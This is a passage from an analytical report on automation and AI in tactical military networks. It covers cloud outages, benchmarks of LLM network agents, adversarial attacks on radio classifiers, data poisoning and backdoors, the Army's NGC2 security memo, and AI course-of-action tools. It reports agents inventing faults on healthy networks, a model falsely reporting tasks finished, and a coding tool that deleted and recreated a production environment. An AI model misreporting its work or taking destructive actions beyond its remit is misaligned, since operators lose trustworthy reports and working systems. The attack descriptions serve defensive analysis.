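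The old formula overstated how bad a busy link was. In Khanna and Zinky's model of the network, a link at 75% of capacity had a routing metric four times that of an idle link, which drove away more than 90% of its traffic. The oscillation also created more work for the network, because large swings in delay triggered more reports and route calculations.

The new formula, installed in July 1987, averaged each estimate of a link's load with earlier ones. It also capped the cost of a busy link at about three times that of an idle one, and limited each change to a little more than half the idle cost. The same 75% load now drove away less than 30% of the traffic. A link that came back into service started at its highest cost, so traffic returned gradually.

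Between May and August 1987, average round-trip delay at peak hours fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, although traffic rose by 13%. Khanna and Zinky credited most of the improvement to the new formula, but some came from the shortest available routes for the traffic, which were 18% shorter in August. However, under the new formula the network no longer guaranteed the route with the shortest delay, even in light traffic.

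The same change went into MILNET, a US military network, so damping has a long record in defence networks. However, it has a limitation with large streams, such as a drone's video feed. ARPANET sent all traffic for a given destination along one route at a time, so it could balance many small streams but could not divide a large one. Moving a video feed to a new link can overload that link by itself.

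### Acting on old information

ARPANET's delay reports were out of date by the time the network had reacted to them. On a tactical network, measurements can also go out of date because vehicles move. If a link's condition changes at random, on average every 30 seconds, the chance that it is unchanged is 97% one second after a measurement, 72% after ten seconds and 14% after a minute. Measuring more often uses more of the network's capacity, as the 40-radio example in the previous section showed. Software can ignore measurements older than ten seconds, but it may then have no data on the links that are having problems.

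A safety check can also go out of date, which caused a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what went wrong in unusual detail.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, they look up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new plan for these directory entries. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that the system would survive the loss of one copy. The failure went through these steps:

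1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then started applying it. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran, but no longer was.
4. The faster Enactor started its routine clean-up of very old plans. It deleted the plan that had just gone into use, and all the addresses in the main entry disappeared.
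5. With its active plan gone, the system was in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan. People had to repair it by hand.

AWS engineers identified DNS as the source after 50 minutes and restored all the entries after two hours and 37 minutes. AWS then switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

No component had broken, and each program followed its rules. The obvious remedy is to compare plan numbers when the change is made, not just at the start, and to have the receiving device reject any plan older than the one it is running. Another is to check whether a plan is in use before deleting it. These checks are easy to implement in a data centre, but on a tactical network every radio has to support the numbering, and older radios may not.

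### Controllers that cannot see each other

The Enactors shared a directory, but two controllers in a split tactical network may have no contact at all. Besides majority rule and reserved channels, planners can use leases. A controller gets authority over a radio for, say, 60 seconds and has to keep renewing it. If the network splits, radios that have lost their controller wait for the lease to expire before they accept a new one, so no radio ever has two controllers at once. For up to a minute, nobody can change those radios' settings. Shorter leases reduce the wait but need more renewal messages.

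Leases also caused the next part of the AWS outage. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one, and it could not renew them while DynamoDB was unreachable. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the software began re-establishing a huge number of leases at once. This took so long that leases timed out before it was finished, which added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management software, and the leases were restored by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database recovered.

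The same thing could happen to a battalion when a jammer stops. Suppose 200 radios each need to exchange 2 kilobytes with the controller over a 64 kbit/s link. The full exchange is 3.2 megabits and takes 50 seconds. If the radios share the link equally and give up after 30 seconds, none finishes, and they all start again. Admitting 50 radios at a time solves the problem because each group needs only 12.5 seconds. The last group still waits most of a minute, so somebody has to decide the order in advance.

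### A unit that gets nothing

Controllers that share out capacity by mission value, as described earlier, can leave a unit without any. Suppose ten units each have a weight of 10 and a reconnaissance platoon has a weight of 1, because planners expected it to have little to report. Jamming then cuts capacity until there is only enough for ten units. The controller drops the platoon and still scores 100 of 101 points, so a display of the total score would show an almost perfect network. If the platoon then runs into an enemy column, its report waits behind the other units' routine traffic.

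Planners can guarantee every unit a minimum data rate. Giving each of the eleven units 20 kbit/s, enough for text and compressed voice, takes 220 kbit/s, or 11% of a 2 Mbit/s link. The controller can assign unused capacity to other units, but it has to reclaim that capacity quickly when the platoon starts to transmit. Alternatively, software can raise a message's priority the longer it waits. This prevents indefinite delay, but if the shortage lasts for hours, old supply requests eventually compete with fire missions.

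During its outage, AWS held back background jobs to keep urgent requests running, then relaxed the limits and cleared the backlog within the day. This worked because capacity returned, which may not happen under sustained jamming, and low-priority traffic could then be delayed until it is useless.

### Faults that spread, and changes nobody can undo

A soldier who enters a wrong setting on one radio loses one link and may notice the mistake before configuring the next radio. Software can send the same wrong setting to 200 radios in a few seconds.

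Automation can also spread a fault by removing working equipment. On the morning after the DynamoDB failure, AWS's load balancers, which divide traffic between servers, ran health checks on new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks alternately misdiagnosed healthy servers as faulty and passed them, so the software oscillated between removing and restoring them. The extra work overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this by turning off the automatic failover.

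AWS is adding a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove. A tactical controller could have a similar limit, such as changing at most four of 40 radios a minute. Changing all 40 would then take ten minutes, which is too slow if a jammer has just hit all of them. A staged change is faster. The controller would test the new settings on one radio for ten seconds, then on four, and then apply them to the rest. This catches a wrong frequency or a missing key, but not a problem that appears only when all the radios switch, such as an overloaded link.

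The worst network changes cut the link needed to correct them. Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 is the standard example. According to Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), the system that manages capacity on its backbone, the network between its data centres, triggered the failure. A configuration change affected the whole backbone, and Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says it looked from outside as if someone had "pulled the cables" from the data centres.

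An automatic safeguard then seems to have made the outage worse. On a mailing list for network operators, Thomas (2021) read Facebook's explanation to mean that its DNS servers withdraw their own routes when they detect that the network behind them is unreachable or unreliable. This is sensible if one site fails, because users go to another. When the backbone failed, every site apparently withdrew its routes, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, measured the outage at more than seven hours. According to Engineering Playbook's *Facebook 2021*, an unsigned summary, the repair tools also relied on the failed network, and engineers had to get into a data centre in person.

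Engineers can easily, by accident, make the tools for repairing a network depend on that same network, and they may then lose those tools when it fails. AWS (2021) disclosed after an outage that monitoring, internal DNS and part of its control software shared one internal network.

A separate control link is the most direct remedy, but a jammer may block that as well. Devices can also undo changes themselves. In a "confirmed commit", a device applies new settings but returns to the old ones unless it receives confirmation in time. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the safeguards of NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network equipment.

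Suppose a controller moves two radios to a new frequency with a 30-second timer. If the new frequency doesn't work, no confirmation arrives and both radios go back, so the link is down for 30 seconds and nobody has to travel to a hilltop to fix it. But if the new frequency works and jamming blocks only the confirmation, the radios return to the frequency they were trying to leave. If the confirmation reaches only one radio, they end up on different frequencies. Repeating the confirmation helps. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of arriving, at least one of five arrives 97% of the time. But no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that both ends agree, a proven result known as the Two Generals' Problem. Radios therefore also need a prearranged channel where they can find each other after losing contact.

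### How far the civil cases apply

The cloud outages show how automation can fail but not how often, because the companies write incident reports only after something has gone badly wrong. Software constantly updates the hundreds of thousands of directory entries that AWS keeps for services like DynamoDB, and few people notice.

The same logical errors can occur in a tactical network, and are probably more likely there. AWS calls the clash between its Enactors unlikely because it required an unusually long delay. Long delays are normal on a jammed radio network, so a check that goes out of date once in several years at AWS might do so every day in a brigade's network.

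The scale applies less well to a brigade, which has far fewer devices, of more varied types. Loss of contact also keeps a bad plan from spreading to a unit, but it blocks the correction too.

A tactical network's greatest disadvantage is that it is harder to recover after a failure. AWS could switch off its automation and leave its data centres as they were, but a moving unit's settings become less suitable the further it travels. Facebook's engineers could reach their equipment by walking into a building, whereas a signal officer may have to send someone to a relay under fire. The officer also has to rule out jamming first, which is hard for soldiers too.

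### The record of manual configuration

People make mistakes too. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an employee following an established procedure in 2017 meant to remove a few servers but mistyped one input and removed many more. One incident is not enough to estimate how often people make such errors, so comparing them with software requires assuming a rate.

Suppose soldiers enter 30 settings on each of 40 radios and get one entry in 500 wrong. They make 1,200 entries, with 2.4 errors on average, and the chance that every radio is correct is 9%. At five minutes per radio, one person needs three hours and 20 minutes to set up all 40. If the enemy then jams the chosen frequencies, soldiers have to redo much of that work.

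With automation, someone enters the 30 settings once and software copies them to all 40 radios. The chance of no errors rises to 94%, but in the other 6% of cases the mistake is on every radio. The average number of wrong settings is still 2.4, because errors are rarer but each one affects proportionately more radios. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from being able to check the settings of all 40 radios by testing one, which takes a minute. One test can't do this when each radio has its own mistakes.

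The gain in speed is harder to dispute. Cutting the time from three hours to seconds is a good reason to automate even if the software makes as many errors as people do, provided that a unit can detect and reverse them.

### Language models as network operators

Ordinary automation fails in situations that nobody programmed it for, such as AWS's deleted plan. Researchers are testing whether agents built on large language models could handle these situations in place of people. The agents read a plain-language description of the problem, run diagnostic commands, study the output and try a repair.

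Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026), in *FaulT-Bench*, tested three agents on eight emulated networks. When a user correctly reported a real fault, the agents scored about 0.93 out of 1 on average for the diagnosis and its explanation, as graded by another language model. They did about as well when the user blamed the wrong device. The researchers also sent reports of faults on networks that were working normally. This table gives the share of completed runs in which each agent nevertheless reported a fault:

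| Agent | Technical report with details | Vague report without names or addresses |
|---|---|---|
| SADE (Claude Sonnet 4.6 with diagnostic playbooks) | 24% | 34% |
| ReAct (GPT-5) | 16% | 45% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 11% | 74% |

The agents usually confirmed that the reported symptom was absent, but kept looking until they found something harmless to blame. SADE's additional playbooks may have given it more things to blame. With the vague reports, Claude Code also ran out of turns before answering in 49% of runs.

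This is a serious weakness for tactical use, because a message from a soldier under fire is likely to be vague, and "repairing" a healthy link can break it. A run took about six minutes on average, roughly as long as one manual step of the PACE plan in the earlier example. The high scores on real faults suggest progress. In *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025), Jiang found that larger models could often detect a problem but still struggled to locate it. However, the tests differ, so the scores are not directly comparable.

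Configuring a network is a separate skill. Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, reported average performance of only 13% to 38% on large, realistic tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *NetConfArena*, gave agents 480 tasks on emulated networks of several routers, with up to 20 turns per task. They then ran hidden tests on the resulting network:

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
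| Qwen3-8B | 5–9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23–42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66–79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74–85% |

The ranges cover runs with and without the models' extended reasoning mode. The strongest model did worse with it, partly because in 8% of runs it reported the task finished without trying to configure anything. Even the best setting failed about one task in seven. If failures are independent, an agent with an 85% pass rate completes ten tasks without a failure only about 20% of the time. Passing also does not guarantee that a change is safe, since the tests could miss side effects elsewhere in the network. Liu and colleagues tested only these two model families, so others may do better.

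The bottom of the table matters most for a unit at the tactical edge. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, about the size that could run on a computer in a vehicle, and it failed more than 90% of the time. People mostly reach the stronger models through the internet, so a unit that lost its links would also lose the agent meant to restore them. The unit could run a larger model on its own servers if it had the power and space.

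An agent's interface to the network can matter as much as its model. Bracciale and colleagues gave one agent the same task through two interfaces. With direct access to the devices' command line, it failed in all six runs. With an interface that accepted only well-formed requests, checked the result and reversed failed changes, it succeeded in all six, at about a tenth of the cost. Engineers have to build that interface first. With only six runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence).

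Limiting an agent's permissions is a further safeguard, and 2026 press reports of agents doing more than their operators intended show why it is needed. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let the company's Kiro coding tool make changes in December, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer system for 13 hours. AWS called the event brief and blamed "misconfigured access controls—not AI", but even this explanation means the tool had permissions it should not have had. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference was later deleted.

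In Bracciale and colleagues' experiment, no agent damaged another user's service, even with direct command-line access. They attribute this to the test network, which kept each user's services separate. Units that share radio channels have much less separation, so an agent's mistake in one company's settings could disrupt a neighboring company's communications.

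## Attacks on the AI and on the data it uses

The controllers and agents in the previous section failed without being attacked. An opponent who understands them can cause the same kinds of mistake on purpose. This may gain the opponent more than blocking a link, because soldiers are more likely to notice a dead link than a controller that keeps every link up but sends traffic where the opponent wants it.

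| Attack | What the opponent needs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jamming | A transmitter in range | Messages on the link fail |
| Shaped signal | A transmitter in range and a good idea of how the classifier works | The classifier mislabels a signal, though messages may still arrive |
| False measurements | A well-timed jammer, or control of one radio that reports on links | The controller moves traffic to the wrong link |
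| Corrupted training data | A way to add or relabel training examples | The model makes errors that the opponent chose, even after the access has ended |
| Stolen device or login | One working device or password | False reports arrive with valid credentials |

### Signals shaped to mislead a classifier

Suppose a radio detects jamming by multiplying each of 1,000 signal samples by a weight of +1 or -1 and adding up the results:

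score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

The radio labels a signal as jamming if its score is above 0. The enemy's jamming signal has samples of size 1 and scores 100. The enemy wants the radio to label it as ordinary interference, so that the controller stays on the jammed frequency.

Adding random noise hardly changes the score, because its effects on the sum mostly cancel out. Noise of size 0.1 per sample typically moves the score by about 3 (0.1 × √1000). But an opponent who knows the weights can choose the sign of each change so that every one lowers the score. Changes of 0.1 per sample then lower the score by 100, to the threshold. The added signal has only a hundredth of the original's power. Random noise would need 1,000 times the added signal's power to move the score that far, and would be as likely to raise it as to lower it.

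Real classifiers are usually neural networks, but many respond to small changes enough like this sum for the attack to work. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In their test on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised a network's error rate from about 1% to 89.4%. Training the network on altered images cut this to 17.9%, but researchers later found stronger attacks that got past such training.

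In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018), Sadeghi and Larsson attacked a classifier that identifies a radio signal's modulation. Signals shaped to mislead the classifier reduced its accuracy much more than ordinary jamming of the same power, and one version of the attack did not require knowing the classifier's exact parameters.

The shaped signal also has to reach the receiver in the right form. In the example, a delay of one sample would misalign the changes with the weights, and the attack would probably have no more effect than noise. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, found that attacks worked only if their design accounted for how the signal changes on its way to the receiver. As a defence, they trained the classifier on signals with added noise,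 which makes it less sensitive to small changes. Both radio studies show a real weakness in the classifiers, but they used simulated signals, so they do not show how often an opponent could exploit it against a moving vehicle.

An AI system that uses several inputs gives an opponent more to attack, but the opponent may also have to fool more than one of them. In Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025), John Breitenbach of the software company RTI describes a classifier that uses radar data, video and a library of known threats to decide whether an object is a bird, a drone or a missile. Whether an opponent has to fool one of these inputs or all three depends on how the software combines them.

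### Steering a controller with false measurements

An anti-jamming radio learns from its failed messages, so an opponent can falsify its measurements with an ordinary jammer. For example, a radio might rate four channels by how often messages get through and mostly use the best one. Three channels deliver 95% of messages and the fourth delivers 60%. After each message, the radio moves that channel's rating a tenth of the way towards the latest result.

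The opponent can listen best on channel 4, so it jams the other three. Five failures in a row cut a channel's rating from 0.95 to 0.56, so about 15 well-timed bursts are enough to move the radio to channel 4. After that, the jammer only has to transmit when the radio tries one of the other channels again, perhaps one message in ten. It lets most messages through on the channel where the opponent is listening, whereas an ordinary jammer tries to stop them. A radio that hops at random, as in the four-channel game, has no ratings to manipulate.

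An opponent who controls a relay can misreport the capacity of its link. Suppose a controller divides traffic between three links in proportion to their reported capacity. Each can carry 2 Mbit/s, but the relay on one of them reports 20 Mbit/s. The controller then gives that link 20/24 of the traffic, or 83%, and the opponent can delay or drop any of it. Encryption still hides the contents, but the opponent learns who is sending, when and how much.

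A check for implausible values would catch a report of 20 but probably not one of 2.5, which raises the link's share from 33% to 38%. The check therefore limits the harm from any one report, but a patient opponent, or one who controls several relays, can still do a lot of damage.

### Corrupted training data

An opponent can corrupt a model from far outside the battlefield, but it needs access to the training images, their labels or the company that trains the model. In a backdoor attack, the opponent adds training examples that teach the model to respond to a particular mark, such as images in which every truck with a certain painted pattern is labelled as civilian. The model then works normally until a truck with that pattern appears. Tests on ordinary images do not reveal the problem because none of them contains the pattern.

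Retraining in the field makes data poisoning easier. Five bad images make up 0.05% of a set of 10,000, but 10% of a set of 50 new pictures of a truck. The U.S. Army already retrains models quickly. In *Next Generation Command and Control*, an official Army transcript from November 2025, Major General Patrick Ellis of the 4th Infantry Division said his soldiers had spent a week training models to recognise wrecked vehicles on a firing range as tanks. When a drone's video showed a wreck, the software labelled it a tank, which generated a fire mission. This was deliberate and sensible for an exercise, but it shows how directly a few days of labelling can affect what the artillery is asked to shoot at.

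Checking a small sample of the data can easily miss bad images. If 50 of 10,000 images are bad, a reviewer who inspects 100 has about a 39% chance of finding at least one. Inspecting 500 raises this to 92%. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises a bad image, but a small painted pattern is easy to overlook. Recording who supplied and labelled each image is probably more useful, because engineers can then remove everything from a source they no longer trust and retrain the model. Unlike jamming, which ends when the jammer stops, the corruption lasts until someone does this.

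### Stolen devices and logins

Encryption and passwords are meant to keep outsiders off the network, so they offer little protection against someone who captures a working tablet. That person can use it to send false reports with valid credentials, and cryptography can prove which device sent a report but not whether the report is true.

A thief could add enemy vehicles to the shared map, move friendly ones, or request capacity that other units need. A thief could also target the software agents that repair networks by repeatedly sending them vague complaints. The agents that Tseng and colleagues tested often reported faults on healthy networks after such a complaint.

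The usual response to a stolen device is to revoke its credentials. But the revocation has to reach every other device, and a unit that jamming has cut off will go on trusting the stolen one. Credentials that expire after a day limit how long this lasts, but the cut-off unit cannot renew its own credentials and may lose access too. When planners choose how long credentials last, they set both how long a thief can keep access and how long an isolated unit can keep working.

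An early version of the NGC2 tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Commanders pushed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with further security controls running in the background. The change is reasonable because soldiers tend to find ways around a login they can't use. But if someone captures a tablet that is already logged in, the background controls become the main protection.

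### The Army's memo on NGC2

The Army found serious weaknesses of this kind in its own NGC2 prototype, which Anduril was building with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies under a $100 million contract awarded in July 2025. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, who was responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk".

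Breaking Defense first reported the story, and *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) covered it in detail for Reuters. Chiulli wrote that the Army could not "control who sees what", could not see what users were doing, and could not verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and the system kept no log of their actions. The prototype also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment.

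These weaknesses make each other worse. With no limits on access, a thief with one stolen login can reach everything. Without logs, investigators can't tell which reports the thief added or which training images the thief relabelled, so they can't reliably remove them. Chiulli warned that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access". The memo also blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight, as quoted by Pomerleau in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

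Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said the company had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform. That may be true, but it does not address the memo's complaints about missing logs and about other companies' applications.

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, accused the leakers of bad faith. "We turned on all of the features that Lattice already had," he said of the company's software platform in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* (2025). He added that these features had not been part of the initial prototype. Luckey therefore disputed only that the problem had lasted. Missing features are excusable in an early prototype, but soldiers were firing live artillery with this one on 16 September, 11 days after the memo. Luckey's remark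 does not make clear whether the features were on by then.

The Army described the repairs more cautiously than some of the coverage did. In a statement quoted in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025), Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army had helped the vendor to "put mitigations in place", which can mean reducing a risk without removing the flaw. Two days after the story broke, Garciga told Stone that many issues had taken only days or weeks to fix, and that he thought one application still had vulnerabilities.

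Access control seems to have taken longer. In mid-October the Army was still introducing attribute-based access control, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. Under this method, software compares the user's clearance, unit and role with labels on the data before it allows access, so the data must be labeled first. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, asked, "How do we get attribute-based access control?" He was speaking about the Army's data in general, so NGC2 may have had simpler controls by then. *Accelerating Transformation* (Marino, 2026), an Army article about a forum held that same week, also describes software security and data access control as work in progress.

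Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," he said, arguing that a conversation would have brought the right people together. Unlike a conversation, which may well be faster, a memo leaves a list of faults that an auditor can later compare with the repairs. Without this memo, the public would probably not have heard of the problem.

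By August 2026 NGC2 had grown to include more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's C2 modernisation, told Axios that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the system. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This is progress since September 2025, when the Army could not see what its users were doing.

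The speed of the reviews is harder to judge. Welch had said in November that approving a new capability took days, down from nearly a year. Faster approval also speeds up security patches. But a code scan would not find a backdoor in an AI model, because the backdoor is in the model's learned parameters rather than its code.

Independent evidence on the repairs is limited. GAO noted in August 2026 that the Army had rated the prototype's technical risk as low, partly because it continued earlier work. That rating measures whether the technology can be built, so it does not contradict Chiulli's warning about intruders. After an exercise in January and February 2026, the Army's evaluators still listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future tests. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* reports that the division's May exercise included cyber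 and electromagnetic attacks, but does not report how well the network withstood them.

### What the defences can do

Radios can authenticate their measurements by attaching a code, computed with a secret key, to each report. The controller rejects any report without a valid code. Including the time in each report also lets the controller reject a genuine report that an opponent has recorded and sent again later. In the earlier example of 40 radios that each report on ten neighbours, a 16-byte code on each 200-byte report adds only 8% to the traffic. Authentication stops anyone without a key from submitting false reports, but it does not protect against a captured radio, or against a jammer that makes a good channel fail and so produces a genuine report of a bad one.

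Cross-checks can catch some of what authentication misses. If a relay reports 20 Mbit/s and the radio at the far end measures only 2 Mbit/s arriving, the controller can treat the relay as untrusted. To defeat this check, an opponent would need to control both ends. But readings from neighbouring radios can also differ because one is behind a hill, so a strict check would reject good data too.

Using independent sensors involves a similar trade-off. If software reports a target only when a camera and a radar agree, an opponent has to fool both to create a false target but can hide a real one by blinding either. Accepting a report from either sensor alone makes targets harder to hide but easier to fake. The designer has to decide which mistake is worse, which is usually a false target for a weapon and a missed one for a missile warning system.

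Limits on the controller work even when nobody has detected the attack. A rule that no link may carry more than half the traffic would have cut the falsely reporting relay's share from 83% to 50%. Other rules might forbid the controller from changing the emergency channel, or require it to send fire missions over two links. But when jamming leaves only one good link, the first rule keeps half the traffic off it. An exception for that case would let the opponent get around the rule by jamming the other links first.

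Automatic isolation of suspicious software also needs limits, because an opponent who can make a healthy application behave oddly could get the defences to shut it down. Losing an application that only displays the weather hardly matters, but if an application carries fire missions, it might make more sense to restrict what it can do and alert a person than to isolate it.

Random choices make it harder for the opponent to plan. If a controller tests links at fixed times, a jammer can stay quiet during the tests and make a bad link look good. Testing at random times, or counting ordinary messages as tests, prevents this. The controller can also keep sending a fifth of the traffic over links it considers second best. This loses some capacity but gives it fresh measurements of those links, and a successful deception captures at most four fifths of the traffic.

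None of these is enough alone. I expect most of the protection to come from authentication and limits on access, which are the least novel and need no AI.

### One network, one break-in

Breitenbach, whose company sells software for connecting military systems, concedes that spreading data over more networks means "you expand the attack surface". In 2015 DOD's testing office warned that flaws in WIN-T Increment 2, an Army network that predates NGC2, put the entire defence network at risk because so many systems were interconnected (Fortune, 2016).

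As a rough illustration, suppose 4,000 devices each have a 0.1% chance of capture during an operation, and a login from any device opens its whole network. If the devices form 100 separate networks of 40, each network has a 3.9% chance of a break-in, and the enemy can reach about 157 devices on average. If all 4,000 share one network, that network has a 98% chance of a break-in, and the average rises to more than 3,900 devices, 25 times as many.

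Separate networks also have a drawback, because they can cut connections that units need. In the port example at the start, the docks depended on a connection between the Army's radar and the Navy's destroyer. That connection can exist without giving every login access to everything. If the destroyer receives only the radar's tracks, a thief with a login from the ship can misuse those tracks but can't read the Army's plans or retrain its models. Limiting units to the access they need therefore keeps the benefit of a wide network while preventing much of the damage.

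The missing access controls are therefore the most serious finding in Chiulli's memo, worse than the number of code flaws, which vendors can patch one at a time. They also matter more as the network grows. Anduril will extend NGC2 to more units, starting with I Corps, under a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion that it won in October 2026 (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

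## AI that proposes courses of action

Traditionally, a commander's staff writes several courses of action (COAs) and the commander chooses one. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides this work into analysing the mission, developing COAs, testing them in wargames, and deciding. Software could help with each part, but the US experiments so far have mostly tested it for developing COAs.

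### From the commander's intent to a ranked list

A COA tool typically works through these steps:

1. It takes in data on the situation, such as the positions of friendly and enemy forces, fuel, weapons and weather.
2. The staff enter the commander's intent, meaning what the commander wants to achieve, and constraints such as a deadline or an area that nobody may strike.
3. The software generates candidate plans.
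4. It checks each plan against rules, for example whether the aircraft has enough fuel to return, and drops those that fail.
5. It scores the remaining plans and ranks them.
6. A person picks a plan, changes it, or rejects them all.

In the port example from the start, a cruise missile is approaching the docks, and the Army battery has no interceptors left, but a Navy destroyer has some. Suppose stopping the missile is worth 100 points and each of the destroyer's interceptors hits 80% of the time. Two interceptors then stop the missile 96% of the time, if their misses are unrelated. The score is the chance of stopping the missile times 100, minus a penalty for each interceptor.

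| Plan | Chance of success | Score at 10 points per interceptor | Score at 20 points per interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer fires one | 80% | 70 | 60 |
| Destroyer fires two | 96% | 76 | 56 |
| Army battery fires | None left | Dropped | Dropped |
| Fighters intercept | Too far away | Dropped | Dropped |

The software recommends firing two interceptors if the staff assign a lower value to each interceptor kept in reserve, and one if they assign a higher value. A commander who expects a second raid would want the higher value, so the staff have to turn that expectation into a number before the software can rank the options.

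A person could work out this example without software, but a staff will look at only a handful of the possible assignments. There are 20,160 ways to assign six of eight aircraft to six targets, one each, and nearly 15 million if each aircraft can take any of three routes.

### Optimisation, simulation and language models

Optimisation searches the possible plans for the one with the best score. It calculates accurately and applies every constraint that someone has entered, but no others. If the program has no rule about cloud, it can assign a heat-seeking weapon to a target under cloud. A badly chosen score can also produce the wrong plan, such as one that maximises enemy losses when the commander wanted to hold a bridge.

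Simulation tests a plan by running it many times with random variations and counting how often it succeeds. A thousand runs give a success rate to within about three percentage points, but that margin covers only the random variation. If the simulated enemy always defends a bridge that the real enemy destroys, more runs will narrow the margin without correcting the error.

Language models can read orders and reports written in ordinary prose, while the other two methods need someone to convert the text into data first. One early system, COA-GPT, takes mission information as text or images and returns plans within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). A language model's plan can read well even when it misstates a fact, gets a distance wrong or leaves something out.

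A sensible design would use a language model to turn the commander's written intent into goals, an optimiser to search for plans, and a simulator to test the best ones. Park and colleagues propose combining rule-based reasoning with learned models, partly because officers can follow written rules but often can't tell why a learned model chose a plan. Their paper describes an architecture and does not test a finished system.

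### The first two DASH experiments

The most detailed public results come from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event in Las Vegas, software teams build tools for one small part of battle management, and military crews try them in a simulation. The tools are microservices, small programs that each do one job inside a larger system.

In DASH-1, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new prototypes, according to Executive Gov. The Air Force claimed that planning was seven times as fast with AI and that mistakes did not increase. However, the crews had already practised by the time they received the software, which may account for some of the improvement. Having half of them start with the software would have separated its effect from that of practice.

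In July 2025, DASH-2 tested "match effectors", the function of choosing the best available weapon system for an identified target. Six companies and one military team took part. The developers watched crews work without AI, then built tools that ranked the options by the commander's intent and often gave reasons. The crews tried the tools in 45-minute simulations, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

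The AI tools in the Air Force's experiments made recommendations in under ten seconds. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), which describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and officials said a single change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

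Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs DASH, told reporters that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds. But he said some of the software's were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported Claude's example, a plan that matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. He said that a two-week sprint left too little time to build in checks for such errors.

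The reported speeds for DASH-2 are hard to reconcile. Claude's figures imply that the software produced a finished set of plans 120 times as fast, or 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, put the gain at 16 times. Ohlund may have included the time people spent reading and choosing plans, but neither officer defined what he was measuring.

The crews also found the tools useful for suggesting options they might overlook. The scenario included Navy destroyers, Army missile defences and satellites, which Air Force crews rarely plan with. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance plane when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. A tool that lists the satellite as an option is useful even if it takes a minute. But the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise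 a message, and the companies struggled to combine data from different sources.

### DASH-3 and the 97% figure

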